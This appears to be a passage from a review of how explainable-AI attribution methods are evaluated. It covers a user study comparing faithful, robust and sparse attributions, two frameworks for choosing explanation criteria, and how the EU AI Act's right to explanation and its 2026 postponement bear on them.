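Nofshin and colleagues measured performance instead of opinions. They constructed four types of attribution rather than comparing existing methods such as LIME and SHAP, because if one method did better, that wouldn't show which of its properties had helped. One type was as faithful as possible. The other three were robust, sparse, or both, and as faithful as those constraints allowed.

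Nofshin and colleagues first tested the attributions on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on 10 examples. Some predicted the model's output using the whole attribution, and others used only its two largest values to imitate limited attention. Three tasks, three artificial models and two kinds of simulated user made 18 conditions. The researchers chose four conditions with clear differences and repeated them with people, who made decisions about imaginary aliens. They recruited 287 participants and analysed the 156 who passed comprehension checks, typically about 10 for each type of attribution in each condition. Each participant studied 10 examples and then answered 30 questions.

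| Task | Best in simulation | All participants | Better-performing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting use of a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful was best | Faithful was best |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Robust | Robust beat sparse | Robust was best |
| Predicting the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat robust-and-sparse | Faithful beat both robust types |
| Predicting the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

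The simulation predicted 17 differences between types of attribution. Seven were significant among all participants and 13 in the better-performing half, and none went in the opposite direction. The second figure is less reliable because Nofshin and colleagues selected the better half of each group after the test. Removing the low scores narrows the spread within each group, which makes differences between groups look more certain.

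The result for forbidden features is the most convincing. The model often relied on the forbidden feature only slightly, and a sparse attribution could omit it. The result also agrees with the high ratings that participants in Liao and colleagues' study gave to faithfulness and full coverage for auditing.

The benefit of robustness is harder to interpret. The model in that task had a long-term trend with small ripples, so the most faithful attribution followed the nearest ripple while the robust one showed the trend. However, many participants who were shown robust attributions ignored them and worked out rules from the examples. These attributions may have been easy to ignore because they hardly changed from case to case, so some of the benefit may have come from distracting people less.

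Nofshin and colleagues deliberately used models that force a trade-off between the properties, and chose many of the test questions because the simulation predicted a difference, so their study shows that the best property can depend on the task, but not how often it does in practice. Two later proposals for choosing criteria, from 2025 and 2026, rely on conceptual analysis and do not test their recommendations on users.

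### Criteria that depend on one another

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, object to treating criteria as equal and independent. They argue that goals such as trust and accountability rest on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a graph with an arrow from each criterion to the criteria that depend on it.
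2. Check whether each criterion has a clear definition, a formula, an algorithm that can achieve it and a way to measure it.
3. Turn the gaps into research tasks.

In the example of a mandatory audit, the goals are legal compliance and informed consent. These depend on properties of the AI system, such as fairness and privacy. To assess those properties, auditors need explanations that they can obtain and understand, and that give them new information about the system.

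Evaluators should test faithfulness before they test whether an explanation helps auditors. If auditors reach wrong conclusions from an unfaithful explanation, the result doesn't show whether a faithful one would have helped. But existing measures of faithfulness did badly on decision trees with known explanations, so Zhang and colleagues are optimistic to class it as something researchers can already measure.

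Some of the proposed dependencies are also doubtful. Justified trust may require faithful explanations, but misleading explanations can lead people to trust a biased model. In the graph for human oversight, the robustness of the AI system depends on the robustness of its explanations. Tan and Tian instead derive robust explanations from robust models, and a model can be robust even if nobody explains it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs reflect their own judgment, that other experts could draw them differently, and that the approach has not been tested on a large scale.

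### Criteria from the EU AI Act

In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (2025), Krutský, Němeček and colleagues choose criteria using the EU's AI Act, which identifies areas where AI poses a high risk, such as education, employment and access to essential services. They group uses in these areas by their main impact, then consider what the person receiving the explanation wants to do with it. They always require faithfulness and add other criteria as follows.

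| Impact or purpose | Added criteria |
|---|---|
| Impact: safety | Robustness, verifiability |
| Impact: surveillance and control | Intuitiveness |
| Impact: access to rights or resources | Verifiability, actionability |
| Impact: influence on behaviour | Actionability |
| Purpose: check a decision against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Purpose: learn how to change a decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
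| Purpose: check compliance with regulation | Verifiability, scalability |
| Purpose: improve the model | Actionability, scalability |

An explanation is verifiable if an expert can compare it with existing knowledge, and actionable if it suggests what to change. For example, a school considering software that detects cheating in exams would combine "surveillance" with "check a decision against expertise", so it would look for faithfulness, intuitiveness, robustness and verifiability.

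For a rejected loan applicant, the table lists faithfulness, verifiability, actionability and intuitiveness, but not robustness. Leaving out robustness is consistent with Fokkema and colleagues' proof that no method can guarantee both robustness and useful advice for every model. Verifiability needs more care, because an explanation that conflicts with expert knowledge may accurately describe a bad model.

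The Act provides only the scheme's risk areas and a right to explanation. The six criteria come from condensing an extended version of the Co-12 list, and the links in the table rest on Krutský and colleagues' own arguments.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains the right to explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems, the right covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person is involved. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

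It is unclear whether people can use the right to explanation before then. The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections.

The delay also gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Such standards could specify how to measure the quality of explanations. However, Krutský and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether the Act requires explanation methods.
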